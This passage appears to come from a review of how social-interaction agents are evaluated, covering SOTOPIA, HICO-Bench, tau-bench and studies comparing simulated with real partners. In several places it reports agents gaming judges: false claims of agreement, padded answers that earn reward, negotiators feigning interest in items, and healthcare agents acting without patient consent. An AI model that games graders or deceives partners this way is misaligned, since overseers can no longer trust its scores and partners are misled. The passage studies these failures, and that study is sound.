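The turn scores accounted for most of the improvement. On the Sotopia-π test scenarios with GPT-5.5 as partner, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 52.5% of episodes, the agent trained without turn scores in 53.2% and the full version in 63.3%. But turn scores also make the reward depend heavily on what the training model rates as good conversation. If the final result counts as 0 or 1, ten perfect turns earn up to 3 points before discounting, three times as much as success. An agent might lose reward by reaching its goal quickly, because the conversation can end there.

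The paper retrained Sotopia-RL on its own data and tested it with four partners. The table gives goal scores on SOTOPIA-Hard for agents that all started as Qwen2.5-7B, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge.

| Agent | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B | Partner: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 |
| Sotopia-RL | 6.92 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 4.34 |
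| SocialRL | 6.34 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 5.54 |

In a retest, Sotopia-RL gained 1.54 points with a partner from the same base model, 0.65 with Qwen3-8B and almost nothing with the two strongest partners. This weakens the claim of steady gains and suggests that the agent had learned habits that work mainly on models like itself. However, the retest comes from a paper on a competing method, and the retrained agent may be weaker than the original.

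SocialRL's gains were more even for this model, but not for every model. With GPT-5.5 as partner, training lowered the goal score on the hard tasks from 6.58 to 5.94 for Qwen3-8B and from 7.05 to 6.22 for Gemma-3-4B.

Three people also rated 100 conversations. The automatic scores correlated with theirs at 0.930 for goals, 0.946 for relationship and 0.816 for the turn scores. These high correlations don't show whether the judge overrates trained agents, as it did with Sotopia-π.

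A goal score can still be debatable, as one of the paper's examples shows. Ethan wants Benjamin to play a board game faster without spoiling the mood. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin himself proposes a one-minute limit, and Ethan gets 0 because the idea wasn't his. The trained model, playing Ethan, proposes a timer, accepts ninety seconds and gets 1. Ethan arguably got more of what he wanted in the first conversation.

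### Adaptive reasoning: rewarding the right amount of thought

Wang and colleagues changed how much the agent thinks before it speaks. Their agent chooses one of four depths for each reply:

- answer immediately
- consider the partner's intention and the right speaking style
- also review the history, both sides' goals and the current situation, and choose a strategy
- imagine how several strategies would play out and combine the results

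At each point in a conversation, the agent writes several replies using different depths of reasoning. Training favours replies that score above the group's average, and depths whose replies score well on average. If all the replies earn the same reward, it favours the depth that uses the fewest tokens. An agent accepting an $80 offer for the chair should therefore learn to answer at once, while one facing a refusal may benefit from more thought. This method performed 7.0% better than a standard one that ignores depth, and used 32.8% less reasoning text.

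Under an early version of the reward, the agent's answers grew longer without any real improvement in strategy, which anyone could see by reading the output. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty that scales down the reward when an answer exceeds a target length. The penalty would not stop a false claim of agreement, because such a claim can be short.

### Predicting which weakness an agent will find

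Developers usually discover such loopholes after training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict them beforehand. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a flawed kind of answer by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If the model never produces that kind of answer, training can't reinforce it, however often the judge would accept it.

The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems with seven different judges, after deliberately making some flawed answers more common. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the weakness with the highest product. The weakness that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were rare and a wrongly accepted answer stood out from the rest of its group.

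Social judges give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, so the result may not transfer directly. The same check would still be easy to try in SOTOPIA. Researchers could count how often an untrained agent falsely claims that its partner agreed to something, then insert such claims into other transcripts and measure how much the judge's goal score rises. They would need to repeat the check during training, because in several of Lyu and colleagues' runs the model later switched to a weakness that the judge accepted even more readily.

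## Whether highly rated conversations reach workable results

A false claim of agreement can fool a judge, but a conversation can also look successful when nobody has said anything false. For example, two colleagues may agree to meet at three when one of them has to leave at two and never mentions it, so the transcript ends in an agreement they can't keep.

A *verified outcome* is a result that a program can check against fixed conditions, such as the hours when each colleague is free. It can differ sharply from the quality of the conversation. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), agents working together in a simulated environment had fewer conflicts when they could talk but were less successful at their tasks. Some of their plans relied on objects that neither agent had seen.

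### Maya, Leo and the client pitch

In October 2026, Kang and colleagues introduced HICO-Bench (Hidden Information and Checkable Outcomes), which compares judge ratings with verified outcomes. In its main example, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch at 10 the next morning. Both know that Maya is due to present and that Leo may present only if she can't attend. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants.

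Leo might kindly offer to take over. If Maya can attend and only wants him to review a slide, taking over would break the rule they both know and deprive her of a presentation she could have given. Leo can find the right plan only if he asks or Maya tells him.

Each scenario has two versions, called *worlds*. They share a public description but differ in one private fact, which the researchers chose so that no plan is correct in both. For example, Maya can attend in only one world. An agent that proposes the same plan whatever its partner says can therefore succeed in at most half of its tasks.

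The 180 scenarios fall into six families of 30.

| Family | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Resource allocation | Neighbours divide a $240 bill for repairing a fence | The shares add up to $240 and respect both neighbours' limits |
| Authorisation | A client asks a consultant for an extra hour of review | The consultant approves only what they have authority to approve, and otherwise refers the request |
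| Bounded quantities | A buyer and a seller agree on a number of apple crates | The number is within both sides' acceptable ranges |
| Joint scheduling | Studio partners arrange a 20-minute celebration | The slot is long enough and both partners are free |
| Shared-resource scheduling | Two photographers each need a tripod for ten minutes | The bookings suit both photographers and don't overlap |
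| Set-based consent | Two people choose which topics about their beliefs to discuss | The topics match a required set and are all permitted |

The test uses 60 scenarios, ten from each family. Each model plays both roles in both worlds, which gives 60 × 2 × 2 = 240 tasks.

### Two records and two checks

After the conversation, each agent separately fills in a form with the plan it believes they agreed on and the kind of result: an agreement, a refusal because no plan suits both sides, or a referral to someone with more authority. A program then checks *feasibility*. Any plan passes if the two forms match, the kind of result is right for that world, and the terms satisfy both agents' private conditions.

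A language-model judge makes the *integrity* check. It reads the conversation and both records and looks for four faults:

- a factual error that nobody corrects, such as a claim to authority that the speaker lacks
- repeated exchanges that make no progress
- a record that contradicts what the agents said
- text from the form leaking into the conversation

Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *Verified success* is the product of the two, so it requires both.

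A conversation can fail integrity even if the records are correct. In one example, Finley and Harper want to use the same table, and the times they can use it are four minutes apart. The untrained Qwen3-8B says the times overlap, and its partner accepts this. Both agents file a correct plan anyway, and the program passes it even though the conversation doesn't support it.

Evidence from another benchmark supports checking how agents reach a result as well as whether they reach it. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those successful runs. Most often, they acted without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of its successful runs.

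### Results for thirteen models

Kang and colleagues tested thirteen models, each with Qwen3-8B as its partner. Qwen3.8-Max judged integrity and also gave the SOTOPIA ratings.

| Model | Goal score | Passed feasibility | Passed integrity | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 87.5% | 86.3% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 81.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% |
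| GLM-5.3 | 9.65 | 73.8% | 75.8% | 67.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 9.52 | 75.0% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.38 | 72.1% | 72.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.62 | 72.5% | 69.6% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.44 | 68.3% | 66.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.21 | 64.2% | 62.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 62.1% | 63.3% | 51.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.18 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 50.4% |
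| Qwen3-8B | 7.47 | 49.6% | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Of the 2,806 conversations with a goal score of 8 or more, 1,010 (36%) did not achieve verified success. The failure rate across all conversations was 39.6%, so keeping only the highly rated ones would have removed few failures, largely because the judge gave 90% of conversations at least an 8. The remaining conversations failed about 72% of the time, so a low goal score was a useful warning.

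The goal scores were more useful for ranking models than for identifying individual failures. In the table, the rank correlation between goal score and verified success is 0.78. The clearest exception is GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a slightly higher goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash but a verified success rate 30 points lower.

The published rates also make it possible to separate the failures by cause.

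| Reason for failure | Failed tasks | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 649 | 53% |
| Integrity only | 336 | 27% |
| Feasibility only | 250 | 20% |

The program rejected the records in nearly three quarters of the failures. The paper doesn't give this split for the 1,010 highly rated failures, but only 336 failures in the whole benchmark passed the feasibility check, so at least 674 of the 1,010 must have failed it. At least 24% of all highly rated conversations therefore ended without a feasible, matching plan, regardless of the integrity judge's verdict.

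### How much of the gap is the goal judge's error?

The goal score measures one role's success, while verified success depends on both roles. If one neighbour wants to pay no more than $100 of the fence bill and gets the other to accept $140, the judge can correctly give the first neighbour a 10. The plan still fails if the other neighbour's limit was $120. The opposite can happen in authorisation tasks. In one, Avery asks the consultant Blair for a free hour of review, which Blair has no authority to approve. The correct result is a referral to the agency lead, but Avery may score low because she leaves without the hour.

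Some mismatches depend on the integrity judge. Luna passed feasibility as often as GLM-5.3, and 52 of its 115 failures were on integrity alone. Its gap to Gemini shrinks from 30 points to 13 if only the program's check counts. Two of the four integrity faults, repetition and leaked form text, can occur in a conversation that produces a good plan.

Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, the two judges mentioned earlier, agreed on integrity in 90% of 240 conversations. In all 24 disagreements, Kimi-K3 passed a conversation that Qwen3.8-Max failed. Kimi-K3 passed 40% of the conversations and Qwen3.8-Max 30%, so a different judge could noticeably change the absolute pass rates. The 240 conversations came only from Qwen3-8B and versions trained from it, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judges agree about Luna or Gemini.

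Two human experts also reviewed 48 conversations from the small model before and after training. Their judgements matched the program's feasibility decisions every time and the judge's integrity decisions 82.2% of the time, so the feasibility result is better supported.

The weak partner, Qwen3-8B, is another concern because it writes half of each conversation and files one of the two records. A strong agent can fail because the partner misreports a plan that both had stated clearly. This seems to have been rare in a smaller test of the untrained Qwen3-8B, where the tested agent's own record was feasible in 62.5% of 48 tasks and both records were feasible and matching in 60.4%, a difference of one task. Gemini also succeeded in 82.5% of tasks, so the partner usually did well enough for a good agent to succeed. Still, the models might rank differently with a stronger partner, as they did when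 *SocialRL* changed the partner in SOTOPIA.

The same small test shows how much of the difficulty comes from hidden information. Kang and colleagues either hid or revealed the private conditions, and either let the agents talk or had them file their records without talking. The table gives the share of tasks that passed feasibility.

| | No conversation | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Private conditions hidden | 10.4% | 60.4% |
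| Private conditions revealed | 41.7% | 72.9% |

Talking helped even when the agents already had all the information, probably because several plans can work and the agents have to agree on one. But when they had full information and could talk, they still failed 27% of the tasks. Some failures therefore reflect poor reasoning or record-keeping, and a model that is better at arithmetic and filling in forms could score higher without being any better at asking questions.

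### Training on checked results

Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on these outcomes. A conversation gets 0.8 points for feasibility and 0.2 for integrity. Sotopia-RL uses a judge to divide credit among utterances, but their method, PaCPO (Paired-Credit Policy Optimization), uses the paired worlds. The agent plays the same role in both. After each turn, the software asks the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and checks that plan in both worlds. Before Leo learns whether Maya can attend, his plan is the same in both worlds and can fit only one. Once she has told him, his two plans should differ, and each should fit its own world. PaCPO gives credit to the turn where this happens and subtracts it from the final reward, so the total stays the same. In the paper's worked example, the rewards for three turns change from 0, 0 and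 1 to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65.

Training with PaCPO raised verified success from 49 of the 240 tasks (20.4%) to 68 (28.3%). Two standard training methods with the same reward and number of conversations reached 25.0% and 26.3%. PaCPO's lead over the better of them was only five tasks, and the main comparison used one training run per method, so the advantage of pairing the worlds could be due to chance.

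Most of the gain came from integrity, which rose from 25.8% to 35.4%, while feasibility rose only from 49.6% to 52.9%. A smaller model from the same family as the test judge judged integrity during training, so the agent may have partly learned what these judges accept. In resource allocation, the trained model passed feasibility in 77.5% of tasks, but training left its verified success unchanged at 17.5%.

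The human experts compared how well the trained and untrained models helped their partners in 24 matched pairs of conversations. They preferred the trained model in eight pairs and the untrained one in five, rated the two as similar in three, and found both inadequate in the other eight.

### Dividing items and changing databases

Researchers used rules to check negotiation outcomes well before SOTOPIA. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two participants divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the whole set. Afterwards, each separately recorded the division, and both scored zero if their records conflicted or they had reached no deal.

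These scores are an early example of the gap between fluency and results. A model trained to imitate human negotiators wrote fluently but conceded too much, and averaged 4.7 points to people's 5.8. A version trained to maximise its score, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each reply, averaged 8.0 points to people's 7.1 in the deals it made. But it reached a deal in only 57% of its conversations with people, compared with 77% for the imitating model, so its average over all conversations was 4.6.

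The point system did not penalise deception. Some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. A program that checks only the final division gives them full credit. HICO-Bench's integrity check could catch some false statements. Its feasibility check accepts any plan within both sides' limits, so unlike *Deal or No Deal?* scores and the bargaining margins described earlier, it doesn't measure how good a deal is for either side.

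*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies rule checks to customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer, uses software tools and follows the company's policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. This catches an agent that politely confirms a flight change but never makes it.

The check is reliable only if the answer key and the tasks are sound. When the agent should refuse a request, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket, the correct final database is identical to the starting one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from the university's agent leaderboard, lists problems with the grading or instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark,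 has since corrected many of the tasks. HICO-Bench is less vulnerable to an agent that does nothing, because even a refusal requires two matching records of the right kind.

Programs can also miss real agreements. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a program searched free-form conversations for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. It marked three of 30 negotiations as failures, but at least two had ended in clear agreement. In one, the agent had put the word on the same line as the terms. Asking agents to fill in a form avoids this problem, but it also tests whether they can do so correctly.

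### Games and text worlds

Games have rules that settle who has won, so they need no judge. *SocialGym* uses 22 games, and for some it also measures social behaviour directly. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word and gives clues to show that they know it without revealing it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word itself as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 70% and 96% of their games respectively. This affected the result, because a Chameleon that had been caught guessed the word in 63% of games where someone had named it, compared with 15% where nobody had.

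*SocialGym* is also the best evidence that a judge's ratings can match outcomes. Agreement between judge scores and game rewards was 92.5%, and still 81.0% without the goal rating. But the judge could read a game's result in the transcript, whereas a conversation between Maya and Leo may never mention the fact that makes their plan fail.

Text worlds can track outcomes less definite than a win, such as how much a character trusts the agent. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes a small text-based adventure with four computer-controlled characters. The program scores each character's trust and suspicion from 0 to 100, and in one task the agent must raise the watch captain's trust to 75. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring, returned it to the captain, asked for a recommendation, and completed the task on turn 14 of 50. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68% of its runs, while the weakest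 of the 13 models, OLMo 3.1 32B, succeeded in 4%.

A number stored by a program may still depend on a language model's unverified judgment. In CrucibleBench, a language model labels what the agent says, and these labels help determine how trust and suspicion change. They also affect two of the four ratings in the benchmark's overall score. A second judge agreed with between 21.7% and 84.8% of the labels, depending on which agent was speaking. Without those two ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same family as the labelling model, fell from third to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from seventh to second.

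### Comfort, tact and apologies

A program can check that Leo will review the slide, but not whether he made Maya feel like a burden for asking. The record is the same whether or not he did, and if he says nothing false, the program verifies the conversation as a success either way. *SocialGym* lists resolving a disagreement and building long-term trust among the interactions without a clear winning condition, and Kang and colleagues make the same point about emotional support.

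The thirteen-model results suggest a possible conflict between workable plans and warmth. The three models with the highest verified success had average relationship ratings between 1.99 and 2.22 on a scale from −5 to 5. Every other model except the small Qwen3-8B averaged at least 2.38. Models that point out obstacles and turn down unworkable requests may come across as colder. The judge may also reward reassuring promises without considering whether anyone can keep them. The highest relationship rating, 3.10, went to Qwen3.8-Max, which was rating its own conversations.

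An apology is especially hard to judge by a rule. Suppose Leo forgets to review the slide and apologises to Maya. A program could check whether he named the mistake, avoided excuses and offered to make up for it, but he could do all three and still sound insincere. An agent trained on that check would learn to include the required parts, whether or not they helped. It would be better to ask the person playing Maya whether she accepted the apology and would ask Leo for help again.

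## Whether results carry over to longer, noisier and human interactions

Most SOTOPIA scores come from a single text conversation in English, at most 20 turns long, between two characters played by models. People who cite these scores usually care about something broader, such as how well an agent would deal with a customer or a friend over several months. Researchers have lifted the restrictions of this setup one at a time, and the effects have ranged from almost nothing to the loss of a quarter of the goal score.

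### Forty episodes in a row

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* puts the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes, each with a new scenario and new goals. Both agents keep a memory of earlier episodes. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1, which are now old models, with two forms of memory. One was the full text of every earlier episode, including the agent's past goals. The other was a 200- to 300-word summary of each one, covering what happened, which negotiating tactics either side used and what the agent had learned about its partner.

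With the full text, goal and believability scores fell over the series for all three models, most steeply for GPT-4o. Agents pursued goals from earlier episodes, confused themselves with their partners and referred to the wrong conversation. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 kept near-perfect scores throughout, and Llama-3.1's scores fell much less. GPT-4o did best with 300-word summaries, worse with 50-word ones and worst with 1,000-word ones.

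The researchers attribute the falling goal scores to a severe lack of social intelligence. But they also point out that the scenarios were mostly independent, so an agent could score nearly perfectly by ignoring its memory and treating each one as new. The decline is therefore better evidence that irrelevant text distracts these models than that they can't learn about a partner.

The judge, GPT-4, also had trouble with long histories and overrated believability in later episodes. The researchers therefore added a checklist of eight faults and deducted 5 points for each, so two faults reduce any believability score to zero. A person then reviewed 50 episodes that the judge had marked down for an abrupt or unrelated opening and found nothing wrong with 17. If such false alarms became more common as the series went on, they would exaggerate the decline in believability.

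To test whether agents could use what they remembered, the researchers wrote five harder scenarios that build on earlier episodes. GPT-4o's average goal score was 5.9 without memory and 6.9 with summaries, and the other models scored 6.6 to 6.8 with summaries. People paired with a model still scored high, as they had in the easier episodes. One needed $3,000 from a friend and remembered that she was a graphic designer with many drawings to finish. He offered to help with them for a share of the earnings and got $2,000, whereas the friend usually offered about $500.

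Memory therefore raised GPT-4o's score by about one point. The remaining gap with humans is harder to interpret because the goals in these scenarios conflict. In one scenario, one character wants the answer to a trivia question and the other wants to keep it secret, so they cannot both score 10. If the models' averages include both characters and the human average covers only the human side, part of the gap is unrelated to memory.

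### A partner who is hard to understand

SOTOPIA agents usually write clearly, but many people don't. *Social Veil* (Xuan et al.) measured how much worse an agent does when its partner is vague ("It might work, you know what I mean"), follows different cultural conventions ("We'll think about it" to mean no) or is too emotional to be clear. Each condition had 180 episodes. The table gives averages for the four small models tested.

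| How the partner communicates | Goal score (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) | Mutual understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Vaguely | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| With different cultural conventions | 5.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Emotionally | 5.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Communication barriers such as vagueness lowered goal scores by about a quarter and mutual understanding by about half. They also exposed differences between models that did not show up in ordinary conversations. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini scored 7.73 and 7.60 for goals with a clear partner, but 6.81 and 5.61 with a vague one.

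Xuan and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the models. They either told the agent to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what it had heard, or trained it on successful conversations with difficult partners. Each remedy raised goal scores by an average of 0.2 points, about a seventh of the drop the barriers had caused. Training improved mutual understanding more than the instructions did, but the gain was still small. For Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 0.19 of the 2.28 points lost.

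The set-up may have made misunderstandings unusually hard to repair. A colleague who says "put that thing with the other one" will normally name both things when asked, but the difficult partner was instructed to stay difficult throughout, including by withholding confirmation. The weak results may therefore reflect those instructions as much as the other agent's inability to clear up a misunderstanding.

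### Film scripts and group conversations

GPT-4 drafted most of SOTOPIA's scenarios, so they may leave out situations that a model wouldn't generate. *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) took its scenarios from film and television scripts. GPT-4o extracted the scenes, goals and private information, and replaced details that would identify the source. The researchers then filled each of 245 scene templates with five casts, for 1,225 scenarios. A scene can have more than two characters, each with several goals.

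The models did best at cooperating and managing relationships and worst at competing and resolving conflicts, where they also tended to overestimate their own success. This resembles the pattern in SOTOPIA, where models converse well but often concede too much in negotiations. Changing the characters made no significant difference in 92.6% of the templates, and the number of participants and turns had little or no effect on goal completion. This is mildly reassuring for SOTOPIA's two-character format, but GPT-4o achieved 88% of its goals, so the test had limited room to show a weakness in larger groups.

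AgentSense also tests whether agents can work out each other's private information, with four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 77% correctly after the conversations, but on a sample of 100 questions it answered 62% correctly before any conversation. Most of its correct answers could therefore have come from guessing based on the scene.

Group conversations also need different software, since people in a group rarely speak in a fixed order. In SOTOPIA-S4's simultaneous mode, designed to resemble a group chat, each agent reads its waiting messages and decides whether to reply, so one agent can dominate the discussion while another stays silent. A stress test showed that the software can handle up to 150 agents, but it did not measure whether models that do well in pairs also do well in groups. The workplace tests in SOTOPIA-TOM suggest that they might not, because an agent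 in a group also has to decide whom to ask and whom to tell.

### Customs that nobody explains

In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) built 1,264 scenarios around customs from five countries. A small model, the learner, has a social goal but no assigned character. A larger model plays a local person, who grants the goal only if the learner follows an unstated custom, such as presenting a business card with both hands. A judge then gives the learner 1 for following the custom, 0 for partly following it and −1 for breaking it.

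The learners attempted each scenario three times. In one version of the test, after each conversation they wrote down the customs they had inferred, then consulted these notes on the next attempt. The table averages the results for six models with two to eight billion parameters.

| Country | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| France | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.09 | 0.09 |
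| Japan | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| China | −0.26 | −0.07 |

Every model scored highest for New Zealand. Its customs may be more familiar from English training text, or its scenarios may be easier, since each country has its own set. The language of the conversation mattered less. When two of the models conversed in Chinese, French, Japanese or Arabic instead of English, their average scores without notes rose slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12 and from −0.27 to −0.15.

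Part of the benefit from the notes came from retrying the same scenario. For the two models that improved most, the notes raised scores by 0.21 and 0.18 on repeated scenarios but by only 0.12 and 0.06 on new ones. Liu and colleagues also found that larger and smaller models in the same family often inferred similar customs, although the larger ones behaved better. They conclude that recognising a custom and acting on it are separate difficulties.

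Cultural expectations can also shift within a conversation. Dai and colleagues' method, DyCAC, treats the partner's style as a mixture of national profiles and updates the mixture at every turn. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score on SOTOPIA from 7.39 to 7.93. This gain doesn't show that the cultural tracking worked, because SOTOPIA's tasks don't systematically vary the characters' cultures and DyCAC also includes memory and planning.

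All these tests rely on a model's ability to convincingly play someone from a given culture. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives reason to doubt that ability. It assigned agents value profiles based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and in nearly half of cases the agents failed from the start to express those values.

### When the partner is too easy

A partner's agreeableness can determine whether a negotiation ends in a deal. In SOTOPIA-S4's job negotiation, the model acting as the hiring manager reached a deal in 95% of conversations with highly agreeable candidates and in none with disagreeable ones.

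Simulated people seem to be more agreeable than real ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 write the next 30 turns. A model judge scored the real continuations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. Continuations the models wrote from a plain prompt scored between 8.2 and 9.9 on both. The models' conversations had far fewer interruptions, evasive answers, digressions and misunderstandings than real ones.

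This was hard to fix. When Kamoi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reproduce these behaviours at human rates, it overdid them and scored 1.3 on both measures when writing one turn at a time. Training it on human conversations raised the averages to 5.3 and 5.7, almost exactly the human level, but partly through unnatural repetition, with speakers repeatedly agreeing with each other. The problem may be smaller in SOTOPIA, because one model wrote every speaker's lines in this experiment, and earlier SOTOPIA tests found that characters reach agreement far more often when one model writes them all than when two agents have private goals.

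A shortage of stubborn partners would raise goal scores and make differences in skill look smaller. Suppose a skilled buyer gets its target price from 95% of easy-going sellers and 80% of stubborn ones, while a clumsy buyer gets it from 90% and 30%. If half the sellers are stubborn, the skilled buyer succeeds 87.5% of the time and the clumsy one 60%. If only one seller in ten is stubborn, they succeed 93.5% and 84% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 27.5 percentage points to 9.5.

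A predictable partner could even reverse a ranking. If every simulated seller splits the difference, as in the earlier phone example, the buyer who opens with the most extreme offer does best, although many real sellers would refuse to deal with that buyer. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe this lack of variety as models acting like an "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

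A model can converse politely while giving little weight to its partner's interests. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, November 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents in a foraging game. Two players each choose one of nine locations, where larger rewards come with a higher risk of a predator attack. The pair goes to the midpoint of their choices and shares the outcome. The researchers estimated how much weight each player gave to their partner's outcome, with 0 meaning none. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42% of the agents were at or below zero.

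People and agents both moved towards their partners' preferences overall, but only people detectably responded to their partner's most recent move. Cautious agents also shifted more than bold ones, whereas bold people shifted more than cautious ones. If conversational agents behave similarly, a negotiator who concedes something in the hope of a concession in return would gain less from a simulated partner than from a person. Simulated partners could then inflate scores on tasks that need goodwill and lower them on tasks that need give-and-take. But the agents all ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and never talked to each other.

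### The same agents with simulated and real people

The most direct check is to give an agent the same tasks with simulated partners and with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Simulation*, with GPT-4o as a customer-service agent on retail tasks from τ-bench. They chose 18 tasks on which the agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants as customers, its success rate averaged 45.2%.

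The averages are close only because larger errors cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. The researchers sorted the tasks by five simulated runs each, so chance could explain some of the first difference but is less likely to explain the second.

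The simulation also represented some people better than others. Averaged across difficulty levels, simulated results differed from human ones by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues also found that the simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. On the full set of retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the model playing the customer changed.

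This study tested one agent, so it can't show whether simulated and real customers would rank several agents in the same order. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) measures this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four agents form six pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair have a τ of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The framework scores agents by how often users accept, correct or reject their replies, and can compare a simulator's ranking with one based on real users' reactions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels the reactions for both rankings, so its errors could make the rankings look more alike than they are. *SimulatorArena* (2025) similarly compares simulated and real users' ratings of assistants, both for single conversations and for whole systems. Comparing at both levels is useful because average ratings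 can rank systems correctly even when the simulator poorly predicts the ratings of individual conversations.

Rankings seem to be more stable than absolute scores, at least when one simulated user replaces another. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied AI companions that try to get users to open up. Simulated users often talk so readily that a companion can score well just by asking many questions. The researchers therefore built a simulated user that reveals more only when the companion's behaviour warrants it, and its scores for 12 systems correlated at 0.993 with a published leaderboard. Prompting a frontier model to play the user instead barely changed the ranking but raised every score. The comparison did not include a new test on real users.

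It is still unknown whether SOTOPIA's rankings of models hold when the partner is a person. In the 2023 experiments, people interacted with only one model, GPT-4, so the results can't be used to rank models with human partners. Comparisons between SOTOPIA agents can depend on which model plays the partner, so it would be risky to assume that a ranking from one simulated partner holds for people.

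### What simulation can do that people can't

Testing models with human partners takes a lot of time. Participants in the retail study needed about 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, or roughly nine minutes per conversation. At that rate, testing one model in both roles of SOTOPIA's 450 tasks would take about 140 hours of participants' time, and comparing 13 models would take more than 1,800 hours. Simulation makes it practical to test many models, repeat the runs and try small changes to the method.

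Simulation also allows experiments that are impossible with people. Researchers can restart a conversation from the same turn and try a different reply, while a person would remember the first attempt. They can also change one feature of the partner and keep the rest of its instructions the same. *Social Veil* could attribute its drop in scores to the barriers because the scenarios, goals and models stayed the same. Even if such an effect is larger or smaller with people, researchers can use the simulation to identify which conditions are worth testing on them. Wu and colleagues defend simulation on similar grounds, as a way to explore social patterns and generate hypotheses rather than to reproduce society in detail.

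Some tests would also be unethical to run on unsuspecting people. Researchers can use a simulated elderly relative to test whether an agent will try to talk the relative out of their savings, without putting anyone's money at risk. An attempt is a useful warning to the agent's developers even if it fails. The failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a real relative might be lonelier or more trusting than a simulated one.
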